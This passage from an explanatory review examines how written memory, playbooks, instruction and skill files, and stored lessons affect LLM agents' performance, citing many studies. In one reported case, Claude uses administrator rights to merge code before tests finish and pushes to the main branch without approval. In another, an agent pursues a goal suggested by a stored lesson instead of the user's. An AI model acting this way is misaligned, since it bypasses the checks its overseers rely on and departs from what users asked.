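| No memory | n/a | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, before the test | Yes | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, before the test | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, before the test | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, during the test | No | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, during the test | No | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
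| ACE, during the test | Yes | n/a | 76.7 | 76.5 |

On AppWorld, ACE raised the average from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector could see the correct answers, and to 57.2 when it could not. (The 59.5 for learning during the test comes from a run that began with a playbook from the training tasks. Starting with an empty playbook, ACE scored 56.1.)

Most of the improvement depended on updating the playbook one entry at a time. On the easier half of AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 53.3 to 70.3, but a version without these entry-by-entry updates reached only 56.9. In a separate experiment, scores rose as the number of reflection rounds went from one to five, then fell slightly at ten.

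ACE also worked with newer and older models. With GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, learning during the test raised the average score on the easier half of AppWorld from 54.2 to 65.8. On a set of medical diagnosis questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 75.2% to 90.2% with ACE, but only to 76.4% with GEPA. The two methods scored almost the same on writing database queries.

These are the inventors' own results, but another group has since tested ACE with GPT-4.1 mini. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACE raised success on ALFWorld from 75.4% without memory to 93.3%, and the average score on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 45.1% to 53.6%. ExpeL also did better than no memory on ALFWorld, at 85.1%, but it did worse on WebShop, at 31.6%, which suggests that a method that learns good rules in one setting can learn harmful ones in another.

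When ACE learned during the FiNER test without access to the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Under the same conditions, its accuracy on Formula rose from 67.5% to 78.5%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the feedback. On AppWorld, code that uses an app wrongly often produces an error message, so the agent learns something even if nobody grades its work. When the agent mislabels a number in a company filing, it gets no error message. The Reflector has to judge the label by reading it, and if it approves a mistake, the Curator may store a rule that leads to more mistakes. Formula also has no error messages, but a model can check a calculation by redoing it, which is perhaps why ACE still gained there.

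In another set of FiNER experiments, accuracy depended more on whether the Reflector had the correct answers than on how capable a model it was. With the correct answers available, replacing the Reflector with a weaker model lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.6%, and a stronger model raised it to 78.5%. Keeping the original Reflector but taking away the correct answers lowered accuracy to 71.1%.

Occasional harmful lessons did little damage. Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to write a harmful lesson at every fifth step, and accuracy was still 76.1%. Accuracy fell below the score with no memory only when every lesson was harmful, and it was then 66.7%.

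Not every model did worse on FiNER. GPT-5.1 rose from 73.5% to 75.2% when it learned during the test without the correct answers, and two open models also gained. Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered the FiNER scores of all four models under the same conditions. So an agent that marks its own work may still improve, especially if it does not rewrite all its notes each time. But its user needs some answers checked by a person to know whether it has improved.

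Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, benefit from long and detailed notes, but the evidence is mixed. On FiNER, a playbook limited to 10,000 tokens did as well as one ten times as long. They also accept that a few general instructions may be best for HotpotQA and that one good rule is enough for Game of 24.

### Ratings, version control and rollback

Users at work rarely have correct answers to check an agent against, but they can rate how well a session went. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes a system that uses these ratings to decide which changes to keep. Costa built a prototype for diagnosing faults in online stores.

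After each session, a model reads the transcript and proposes edits to the agent's instructions, its record of the user's preferences, or its tools. The software applies the edits at once, on trial. It then compares the ratings, from one to five stars, for a number of sessions before and after the change. Let r₀ be the average before and r₁ the average after. The software keeps the edit if

r₁ ≥ r₀ + 0.05

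and a statistical test gives no more than a 5% probability of so large a rise by chance. If the edit fails, the model gets one opportunity to repair it. If the repaired version fails too, the software restores the last good version.

The system stores its instructions in git, a version-control program that keeps every earlier version and shows which lines changed. An administrator can see when a bad rule was added and reverse it with one click. The system passes these reversals to the model that proposes edits, so that it does not propose the same rules again.

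In one session, the agent blamed scheduled background jobs for the heavy memory use of a program called php-fpm. Costa pointed out that php-fpm handles only web traffic and that a different program runs the background jobs. The reflection step turned this correction into an instruction. When Costa presented the same problem in a new session, the agent correctly identified heavy web traffic as the cause in its first reply.

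Costa reports that productivity rose from 50 support tickets a month without AI to 120 in a month of working only mornings. This compares the whole system with no AI, so it does not show how much the stored instructions contributed. The agent's success rate on performance problems is more relevant. The share it solved at the first attempt or with one follow-up rose from about 20% to about 90% as the instructions accumulated, though Costa was the only user. The abstract also claims about 80% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than with a "frozen baseline", but the evaluation gives no details of that comparison.

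The statistical test is also much stricter than it looks. If ratings typically vary by about one star from session to session, a rise of 0.05 stars would need more than 2,000 ratings on each side of the comparison to pass. Costa's system made 80 updates in about 300 sessions, or one update for fewer than every four sessions. Unless the ratings jumped each time, most of those changes cannot have passed the test. Early on, Costa rolled back about a quarter of the edits that the model suggested, so Costa's own judgement probably played a larger role than the test in deciding which changes to keep.

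A rating for a whole session has another weakness, which is that it doesn't show which instruction helped. Zhu and colleagues keep a separate score for each entry:

f = (s + 1) / (u + 2)

Here u is the number of tasks in which the agent has used the entry, and s is the number of those tasks that succeeded. A new entry starts at 0.5. After four uses and three successes, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. The software removes entries whose scores stay low after enough use. The score is easy to calculate, but an entry gets credit for every success at which it was present, even if it made no difference. ACE's Reflector looks at what each entry did in a particular attempt, which is more precise if the Reflector judges correctly.

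### Four corrections to a transcript assistant

Suppose an assistant edits transcripts of recorded interviews. It starts with an empty checklist, and over four transcripts its user makes four corrections:

1. "Take out the ums and ers."
2. "Don't guess when a word is unclear. Write 'unclear' and the time."
3. "In this one, call her 'Participant'. She asked us not to use her name."
4. "This is a witness interview. Keep the ums and ers, because it matters where she hesitated."

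The third correction is a one-off, and the fourth is an exception to the first. The table compares a checklist in the style of ACE with one that the model rewrites in full each time. The rewritten version is a made-up example of what can go wrong, and a careful model might do better.

| After correction | Itemised checklist | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1: Remove "um" and "er" (helpful 0, harmful 0). | Remove "um" and "er". |
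| 2 | T1: Remove "um" and "er" (helpful 1, harmful 0). T2: For an unclear word, write "unclear" and the time (helpful 0, harmful 0). | Remove "um" and "er". For an unclear word, write "unclear" and the time. |
| 3 | T1: Remove "um" and "er" (helpful 2, harmful 0). T2: For an unclear word, write "unclear" and the time (helpful 1, harmful 0). | Remove "um" and "er". Mark unclear words. Call speakers "Participant". |
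| 4 | T1: Remove "um" and "er" (helpful 2, harmful 1). T2: For an unclear word, write "unclear" and the time (helpful 1, harmful 0). T3: In witness interviews, keep "um" and "er" (helpful 0, harmful 0). | Tidy speech lightly, mark unclear words and protect speakers' privacy. |

The rewritten checklist no longer includes the instruction to give the time or the rules for handling an "um" in each kind of interview. The request for anonymity has become a vague rule about everyone's privacy, so the model might now remove the name of a speaker who wanted credit.

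The Reflector, not the itemised format, had to identify the one-off from the words "in this one" and the reason that followed. If it had missed them, the checklist would have gained an instruction to call every speaker "Participant". But the user would probably object at the next transcript, the entry would receive a harmful mark, and the user or the software could delete that line without touching the others. A mistake is harder to remove once the model has blended it into a general sentence.

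The fourth correction raises the same problem as the Tokyo date format. The Curator can only add, so T1 stays unchanged and contradicts T3 unless the assistant reads T3 as an exception. With ExpeL's EDIT operation, the model could change T1 to "Remove 'um' and 'er', except in witness interviews", making T3 unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues' system would store such a rule only after collecting several records of the same kind of task, much as the agent in Du's example waited for three corrections about dates.

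With so few lines, a full rewrite would usually be safe, but the risk of losing details grows with the length of the notes and the number of rewrites. If a model had a 99% chance of preserving any one detail each time it rewrote its notes, that detail would have a 55% chance of surviving 60 rewrites. In the itemised checklist, T2 would still have its original wording after 60 updates unless a person or model had deliberately changed it.

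The counters are less reliable than they look. T1 got its two helpful marks because the user didn't complain about the second and third transcripts, but the user may not have read them closely. The version the user finally published would be better feedback. The assistant could compare it with its own draft line by line and find changes the user made without mentioning them, although it would still have to work out which ones were meant to apply next time.

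## Which tasks does written memory improve, and by how much?

The London user's rule about dates is close to an ideal case for written memory. The report comes round every week, so the agent can keep using the rule. The rule fits on one line, and anyone can check whether a date has the day first. The model also had no way to know what this office prefers until somebody told it. More generally, written memory should help when four conditions hold:

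- The task recurs, or new tasks share steps with old ones.
- Somebody can state the lesson in words.
- The agent or its user can check whether the work succeeded.
- The model lacked the information and could not easily have found it.

Few researchers have tested these conditions one at a time, but recent results fit them fairly well. The last condition best explains why instruction files, which many programmers write, have so little effect on whether a coding agent succeeds.

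### Instruction files for coding agents

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, asked coding agents to fix real bugs and add features, with and without an instruction file. They tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, and a small open model in Qwen Code. The 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite come from popular Python projects that have no instruction files, so each agent generated its own with its product's built-in command. CTXBench has 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had added instruction files themselves. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for the task.

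| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Average change in success rate | p-value | Extra steps per task | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | The model | −0.5% | 0.87 | 2.5 | 20% |
| CTXBench | The model | −2% | 0.37 | 3.9 | 23% |
| CTXBench | Developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | 3.3 | 19% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so none of these changes in success is clear evidence that a file helps or harms. However, the developers' files did better than the models' on the same tasks, with a p-value of 0.038. On CTXBench, the average task cost about $0.46 without a file, $0.56 with a model's file and $0.55 with a developer's.

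The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. Agents given a file also ran more tests and read more of the code, which added to the cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but agents with an overview needed about as many steps to reach the code they had to change as agents without one. An agent can already find most of what an overview contains by listing the folders and reading the code.

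A file can be useful even if it scores low on this measure, because tests check whether code works and usually pass whether or not it follows the team's conventions. If a team wants every programmer to use uv, a file that gets the agent to use it is useful even if the success rate stays the same. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to requirements that the project's documentation doesn't already contain. They tested only Python, which models know well, so a file might help more with a less common language.

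Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its attempts without an instruction file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment was small and had about a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point improvement, so it adds only a little to the larger study.

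Khatri's examination of attempts that nearly passed is more informative. One task called for code that refreshes a login token in advance, and the agent instead wrote code that tries again after a failure. It was not missing any fact about the project. It had chosen a poor design, and an instruction file rarely contains that kind of lesson. (Some skills of this kind may be hard to put into words at all.)

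One file did include a warning that the project's full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, which an agent could otherwise learn only by waiting. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. These results come from only five tasks and could be due to chance. But Khatri also cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files reduced Codex's running time and how much text it produced, so such files do not always make an agent more expensive.

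### Skill files written by people and by agents

Skill files have produced much larger improvements. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each task came with one or more skills that people had written for that general kind of problem, and the skills did not contain the task's answer. Each of 18 combinations of a model and an agent program attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without them. A program marked the results.

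The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Since a system that already does well has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain. If p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ the rate with them, the gain is

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so g is 0.197 / 0.532, or 0.37. This means the skills reduced its failures by 37%. The average across all 18 combinations was 25.5%.

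The differences between fields fit the condition about missing information. Pass rates rose by 28.8 points in natural science, where many tasks depend on specialised procedures, but by 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, which models already know well. On one task about detecting intruders in a computer network, the average pass rate went from zero to 81.5%. Skills can also include working programs, and several of the most successful ones did, so the written instructions cannot take all the credit. (Dynamic Cheatsheet's success at Game of 24 came from a saved program too.)

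Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7 points. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, a skill often prescribed a complicated method where a simpler one would have worked.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. The agent first read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. It then attempted the task in a new session with only those skills.

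| Agent and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

It is not surprising that the agent's own skills did less than people's skills. An agent that writes a skill before it has tried the task has little to put in it beyond what the model already knows. It is harder to explain why they did worse than nothing. In some of Claude Code's runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. Other skills contained confident mistakes. One told the agent to treat the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, which made its answer for the object's mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. (Li and colleagues later changed the marking program to accept the millimetre reading, so the original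 scores exaggerate the harm from this skill.)

In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues checked, the agent never opened its skills. Unopened skills cannot have misled the agent, so part of the drop remains unexplained. The experiment is good evidence against having an agent write skills in advance, but much weaker evidence about lessons that an agent writes after an attempt, when it has seen what went wrong.

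The figures for skills written by people probably overstate what a typical user would gain. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that researchers usually hand-pick the right skill for each task and start the agent with an empty memory. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose from the skills its user has installed, and it often has notes from earlier work. The paper describes a test that varies both the skills and the memory. SkillsBench has also changed over time. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), different papers have used different versions of its tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

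### Learning from labelled examples

A company may have a few hundred past cases with the right answers and want an agent to handle new ones. The agent can check every practice attempt against those answers, so this setting is a good test of the other conditions. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues at Megagon Labs ran such an experiment with six models in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025).

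The model answers each practice question, then a second copy of the model sees the correct answer and writes a critique. The critique states the right answer, explains it for this case, and gives a broader lesson. The system stores the critiques in two forms. Episodic notes pair each question with its critique, and the model receives the five most similar notes with each new question. Semantic notes summarise all the critiques in a single list of advice, much like standing instructions.

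The seven sets of questions included ones on citations in medical articles, true-or-false medical statements from PubMed, and predicting what a particular person likes. The table shows averages across the six models.

| What the model read | Gain over no memory, all seven sets (points) | Accuracy on PubMed | Accuracy on personal taste (four sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | n/a | 67.5% | 53.9% |
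| Similar questions with correct answers only | 3.5 | 66.6% | 59.7% |
| Semantic notes | 3.7 | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| Episodic notes | 7.6 | 66.0% | 63.9% |
| Both kinds of notes | 8.1 | 67.3% | 64.2% |

The full system scored 8.1 points higher than one with no memory. Its advantage was 4.6 points over a model that can look up similar questions and their answers, which is a fairer comparison. Adding the list of advice to the episodic notes raised the average by only half a point, and the list on its own did about as well as plain examples. This suggests a risk in reducing past work to a checklist, which leaves out detail that the examples contain.

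On average, notes did not improve results on PubMed. Each question there depends on a specific medical fact that other questions rarely need, so a saved critique can be correct and still have no later use, as expected from the condition about recurring tasks. All the kinds of notes helped on questions that depend on a person's taste, which recurs from one question to the next.

The notes also reduced computation. Models that reason at length before answering wrote about 32% less reasoning when given critiques instead of examples alone, because the critiques already supplied some of the conclusions.

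### Suggestibility

Some models made much better use of the notes than others. To explain why, Hassell and colleagues measured suggestibility, which is how readily a model takes up advice in its context. They gave each model a critique based on the correct answer to the question, then a misleading one based on the wrong answer. If A(true) and A(false) are the model's accuracy in the two cases, its suggestibility is

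S = A(true) − A(false)

On a test of putting items in order, GPT-5 answered every question correctly when the critique was truthful but only 26% when it was false, a suggestibility of 74 points. It scored 81.6% without any memory, so false critiques often led it to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

Llama 4 Scout had the lowest average suggestibility, at 56 points, and memory beat the better of the two baselines on only three of the seven question sets. Across all 42 combinations of model and question set, suggestibility correlated moderately with the gain over no memory (0.40), but its correlation with the gain over plain examples was close to zero. Suggestibility seems to affect whether a model uses its notes, but it does not explain what the critiques add to the examples.

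A high suggestibility score is not always desirable. A model that used every truthful critique and rejected every false one would score zero, because it would be right in both cases. The critiques also state an answer to the question the model faces. Standing instructions usually require a model to apply a general lesson to a new case, which is harder than accepting an answer.

### Repeated procedures

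Household chores share many steps with one another, as do website tasks, so an agent that has learned to find and heat an egg can reuse most of the procedure for a potato. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes MACLA, a system that divides records of past tasks into such procedures. Each procedure has a goal, starting conditions, actions and an expected result. MACLA produced 187 procedures from 2,851 records of ALFWorld's household tasks.

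MACLA counts how often each procedure has succeeded (α) and failed (β), and estimates its reliability as r = α / (α + β). It then chooses the procedure with the highest value of

relevance × r × V − risk × (1 − r) × C + b

where V is the value of success and C is the cost of failure. Relevance is how closely the procedure matches the present situation, and risk is the share of its past failures that happened in similar situations. The last term, b, favours procedures with a short record, so that the agent tries them. Take a procedure with eight successes and two failures, a relevance of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5. If V is 1 and C is 0.5, it scores 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 before the bonus. If no procedure scores high enough, the model works without one. Choosing by reliability made a real difference: without it, success on ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms fell from 90.3% to 81.2%.

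The overall improvement looks enormous because the same model without memory, Llama-2-7B, scored zero on ALFWorld. Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and a current one would start much higher. Forouzandeh and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from other papers. MACLA's average of 78.1% includes a travel-planning test for which most of those methods have no score. Without that test, its average is 76.8%, compared with 69.4% for the best method that trained the same model's weights. That method did slightly better than MACLA on the online store and database queries.

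The agent reused 78% of its stored procedures on ALFWorld but only 51% on database queries, where less of the work repeats. A procedure for finding a mug also works for a cup, but a query written for one database refers to columns that another does not have. Queries are also short, so they have few steps to reuse.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about more capable models, although the models it tested date from early 2025. Its agent starts with an empty memory and judges for itself whether each attempt succeeded. It then writes short strategies from both successes and failures, and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. The paper tests the agent on WebArena, which uses copies of ordinary websites such as a shop and a forum, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems similar to SWE-bench Lite.

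| Test and model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Average steps without and with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 and 8.3 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 and 7.4 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 and 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 and 27.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 21.1 and 19.8 |

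On software tasks, lessons from the agent's own attempts raised success by 3 to 5 points and saved steps, while instruction files that gave an overview of the project mostly added steps. This comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. Written strategies helped more than raw records of past work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a method that stored whole records scored 53.4% on the software problems, slightly lower than with no memory.

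Memories transferred less well to less familiar tasks. With memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved four of 29 tasks that spanned several websites, compared with three without it. On unfamiliar types of site in Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, the share of tasks it completed without a mistake rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

On WebArena's shop tasks, the agent judged its own success correctly 72.7% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, the results hardly changed, though a perfect judge gave the best score. So the agent needs some way to check its success, but the check can be imperfect. On a website, an agent can at least see what its actions did, whereas ACE had no such evidence on FiNER.

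### Long tasks

Makers of agent products also publish figures, which need some care. Anthropic reports a 39% improvement on its internal tests of multi-step search from combining its memory tool, which lets Claude save notes in files, with context editing, which removes old tool results from the context window. Context editing alone gave a 29% improvement. If both figures are relative to the same starting score, the score with both features was about 8% higher than with context editing alone.

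The test also concerns a different problem from the London user's. Notes that help an agent finish one long search after older material has left its context window may not help it write a better report next week.

### Adapting to one person

In Hassell and colleagues' tests of personal taste, the model had to pick which of two equally popular films, books, games or anime series a person was more likely to prefer. There were ten people for each type, and the model could learn from 25 earlier choices by each person. GPT-5 was right 52.5% of the time without memory, hardly better than chance, and 69.6% with both kinds of notes.

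GPT-5 reached 69.2% with only examples of the person's choices and no critiques. A capable model can apparently infer someone's taste from what they chose, so a written explanation adds very little. Some lessons, such as a date format, fit in one sentence, but a list of advice about someone's taste in films loses much of what the examples convey.

The PersonaMem tests are closer to an assistant's work than predicting a choice is, because they place preferences inside conversations. The original, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), has over 180 conversation histories for 20 invented people whose circumstances and preferences change over time. About 6,000 questions test whether a model remembers facts, notices the changes and adjusts its replies. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which focuses on preferences that users reveal without stating them, notes that even leading models had struggled with the original's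 long histories and changing preferences.

The newest version, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), uses the social media records of 200 real people, who averaged more than 4,000 actions each over 30 days. Software infers preferences from repeated actions, discards those with weak support, and generates a simulated digital life for each person across six apps. These simulated lives are more realistic than those of invented people, but the real people never use the assistant or say whether it understood them correctly.

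That leaves out much of what matters in daily use. A good trial would give two groups the same assistant, one with memory and one without, and follow them for several weeks. It would measure how often people repeat a correction, how much of the assistant's work they have to redo, and how often the assistant wrongly applies an old preference. Neither PersonaMem-v3 nor the tests of taste can provide these measurements, and the only user of Costa's fault-diagnosis agent was its inventor.

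### Expected benefit by type of task

The ratings in the last column take into account who ran the test, how large it was and how closely it resembles ordinary use.

| Type of task | Expected benefit from written memory | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following a simple rule the model could not guess, such as a date format or a required tool | Large effect on behaviour, often with no effect on test scores | Moderate: Gloaguen and colleagues measured the use of tools named in the files |
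| Fixing bugs and adding features in Python, with a general instruction file | Little or none, and about 20% more cost | Fairly strong for success rates; results on cost conflict |
| Specialised work, with skills written by people | About 17 points on average | Strong for hand-picked skills, weak for skills an agent has to choose itself |
| The same work, with skills the agent writes in advance | A loss of 8 to 12 points | Moderate: Li and colleagues tested three combinations, with some flaws in the procedure |
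| Web and software tasks with shared steps, with lessons from past attempts | 3 to 8 points and fewer steps | Moderate: the inventors' own tests, on models from 2025 |
| Household tasks in a simulation | Very large for a weak model | Weak for current models: Forouzandeh and colleagues used one from 2023 |
| Questions that each need a different fact | None on average | Moderate: six models, but one set of questions |
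| Predicting a person's taste from earlier choices | About 10 points on average, and 17 for GPT-5 | Moderate: ten people for each of four types of media |
| Long searches that overflow the context window | Some, mostly from context editing | Weak: Anthropic's internal test |
| Helping the same person with their work for weeks | Probably positive for stable preferences, but of unknown size | Weak: one user's account |

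## Why do stored instructions fail to change behaviour, or stop being right?

Suppose a user has corrected the date format in the London sales report, but the June report comes out with the wrong format. The agent may have saved only a vague note, such as "be careful with formatting", or no note at all. It may have saved the right line somewhere the software did not look. The model may have read the line and written 5 June as 06/05/2026 anyway, perhaps because a hundred other lines surrounded it. A newer line about a client in New York may contradict it. Or the report may follow the line exactly and still be wrong, because the office has since decided to write months as words. These problems look much the same to the user, but retyping the correction will fix only some of them.

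### Lessons recorded badly, or not at all

*Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a bug that kept coming back. Meiklejohn was building an app for music fans with Claude, and one feature was supposed to mark a concert as live at its start time. The database supplied dates in a longer form than Claude's code expected, so the feature never worked. He and Claude repaired it on the evening of a concert. The next day, Claude wrote a companion feature with the same bug and undid the first repair. A second repair fixed only the companion feature properly. The original failed silently again until Meiklejohn noticed that no concert had gone live for two days.

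Meiklejohn concludes that Claude saves lessons without learning from them, and that its memory has prevented no mistakes at all. The order of events supports a narrower conclusion. The last failure came from code in the second repair, and Meiklejohn added the rule "verify runtime behavior, not just code correctness" to CLAUDE.md after that repair, so Claude had apparently written the faulty code before the rule existed.

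A few days later, Claude used administrator rights to merge a change before the automatic tests had finished. It had also skipped the tests on the night of the concert, but had never saved a note about it. Claude then sent another change straight to the main version of the code, and saved a note against doing so only after Meiklejohn objected. He expects Claude to ignore the new notes as well, but his account ends too early to know whether it did. The mistakes that notes prevent are also hard to count, because nothing visible happens when a note works.

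His rule about runtime behaviour also doesn't specify when to act or what to check. Another line in his file, "Always restart servers after backend changes", specifies when to act and what to do. A better rule for the date bug might be "After changing code that reads dates, run it on a real database and check that a concert changes status." The last repair added four automatic tests that do almost exactly this, and they can catch the bug whether or not Claude remembers it.

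The easiest remedy for someone who does not write code is to ask the agent, right after correcting it, to show the exact line it saved. The user still remembers what the correction meant and can see whether an instruction meant only for London reports was saved as one that always applies. A correct line can later be lost through context collapse, so it helps to keep a copy of any instruction that took effort to get right.

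### Lessons the agent does not find

A search may miss a relevant entry even when the store contains no mistakes. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used questions from MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tests in which later facts replace earlier ones, to test a system that removes outdated entries from memory. DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered 89% of questions correctly when the collection of facts was short and each question needed only one of them, but 4% when the answer depended on combining several facts.

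Accuracy on single-fact questions also fell as the collection grew, from 89% to 68% on a medium-length version and to zero on a very long one. A system that never removed anything scored 35% on the longest version. These tests had only 20 to 100 questions each, but the pattern is plausible because all the systems picked entries by matching words. A question such as "Which date format does Priya's office use?" may share only her name with an entry that says Priya works in London.

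Loading standing instructions in every session avoids this risk. For instructions that apply to one kind of task, an automatic trigger such as a file pattern is safer than letting the model decide when to load them, because agents rarely opened their own skills in the SkillsBench runs that Li and colleagues checked.

A user can test retrieval by opening a new session and giving the agent an ordinary task. Asking "What date format do I like?" is a weaker test, because the question contains the words a search needs.

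### Lessons the agent reads and ignores

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use the lessons they read. They damaged the lessons and checked whether success rates changed, because an agent that relies on a lesson should get different results when the lesson is replaced with nonsense. They tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a system for groups of agents, with models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

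| Alteration | To records of past tasks | To written lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied | Heading kept, records removed | Heading kept, lessons removed |
| Disordered | Steps shuffled | Some words replaced by error codes |
| Irrelevant | Records of unrelated tasks | Remarks such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" |
| Filler | Not tested | Rows of symbols such as dollar signs |

Emptying the records or replacing them with irrelevant ones lowered success sharply on most tasks, while altering the lessons usually made little difference. Records continued to affect success more than lessons across six sizes of the open model Qwen3, even though the larger models were better at the tasks. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so its agent had no records to use instead. Removing its lessons lowered success on all four types of website tested, but replacing them with irrelevant remarks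 or rows of symbols worked almost as well as keeping them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues give three explanations for why stored lessons fail to change behaviour. First, many lessons were too vague to guide an action. Second, some tasks needed no help from memory, and on two sets of 100 factual questions, damaging the records made little difference either. Third, the lessons had little influence on the model's output. The researchers scored each part of the prompt by multiplying the model's attention to it by the sensitivity of the output to that attention. The lessons scored low throughout, and in the later layers the agent's own recent actions and their results had by far the most influence.

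The experiment has weaknesses. Most of the words in the "corrupted" lessons survived, so an agent could still follow them and do just as well. The researchers also judged the lessons' influence mainly by success rates, but a lesson can change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds, as instruction files did in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests of coding agents.

Sometimes the agents gave the lessons too much weight. The researchers looked at web tasks that an agent completed without lessons and failed with them. On the shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash pursued a goal suggested by the lesson instead of the user's in 45% of these failures. In another 32%, it relied on an assumption about the page that was no longer true, and in the remaining 23% it jumped to a conclusion without checking. The study is good evidence that general advice often has little or no useful effect, but much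 weaker evidence about an instruction as specific as the London date rule.

In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same group then kept the notes the same and varied whether the agent read them at the start of a task, at every step, or only when it requested them. Reading on request gave the best results in nearly all the tests. When the researchers trained a small model on ALFWorld's household tasks using each method, reading on request scored 5.3 points higher than reading at the start and 8.0 points higher than reading at every step.

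They also tested whether it mattered when the agent received notes. In one version, the agent asked for notes but received an empty space. In another, it received real notes at random times, about as often as it would have asked for them. The figures are success rates with ReasoningBank's notes.

| Model and test | Notes when the agent asks | Empty notes when it asks | Notes at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
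| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.4% | 71.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.7% | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.8% | 86.6% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.3% | 50.9% | 48.3% |

Here the content of the notes did matter, by about 2 to 5 points. Real notes at random moments did worse than empty notes at moments the agent chose, which suggests that unneeded advice can distract the agent.

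However, reading on request would be a poor way to deliver standing instructions. The agents tended to request notes when they were uncertain about the next step, and GPT-5.2 never requested ReasoningBank's notes in the three tests. An agent that writes 06/05/2026 is probably not uncertain, because it has a familiar format and no reason to check whether the office uses another. The date rule therefore has to be in the context from the start, although notes that help with a hard step can wait until the agent requests them.

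Adding an example to a rule, such as "Write 5 June 2026 as 05/06/2026", would probably also help, since agents made more use of past records than of general lessons. This follows only indirectly from the experiments, but an example takes just a few words and makes the rule's meaning clear.

The most reliable way to make a rule hold every time is to put it into code. A short script can take the dates from the sales data and print them with the day first, so the model never has to choose a format. For Meiklejohn's app, the service that holds the code can refuse any change that has not passed the tests, as long as Claude lacks the administrator rights to override it. This works only for rules that a program can check. An instruction like "be tactful with the Leeds office" has to stay as text because no simple script can enforce it.

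### Lists that grow too long

A model may follow each instruction well on its own and still miss some when there are many. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 required keywords. When all 500 were required, the best model included 68% of them. The strongest models held steady up to a certain number of keywords and then declined faster, a pattern that *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls "threshold decay".

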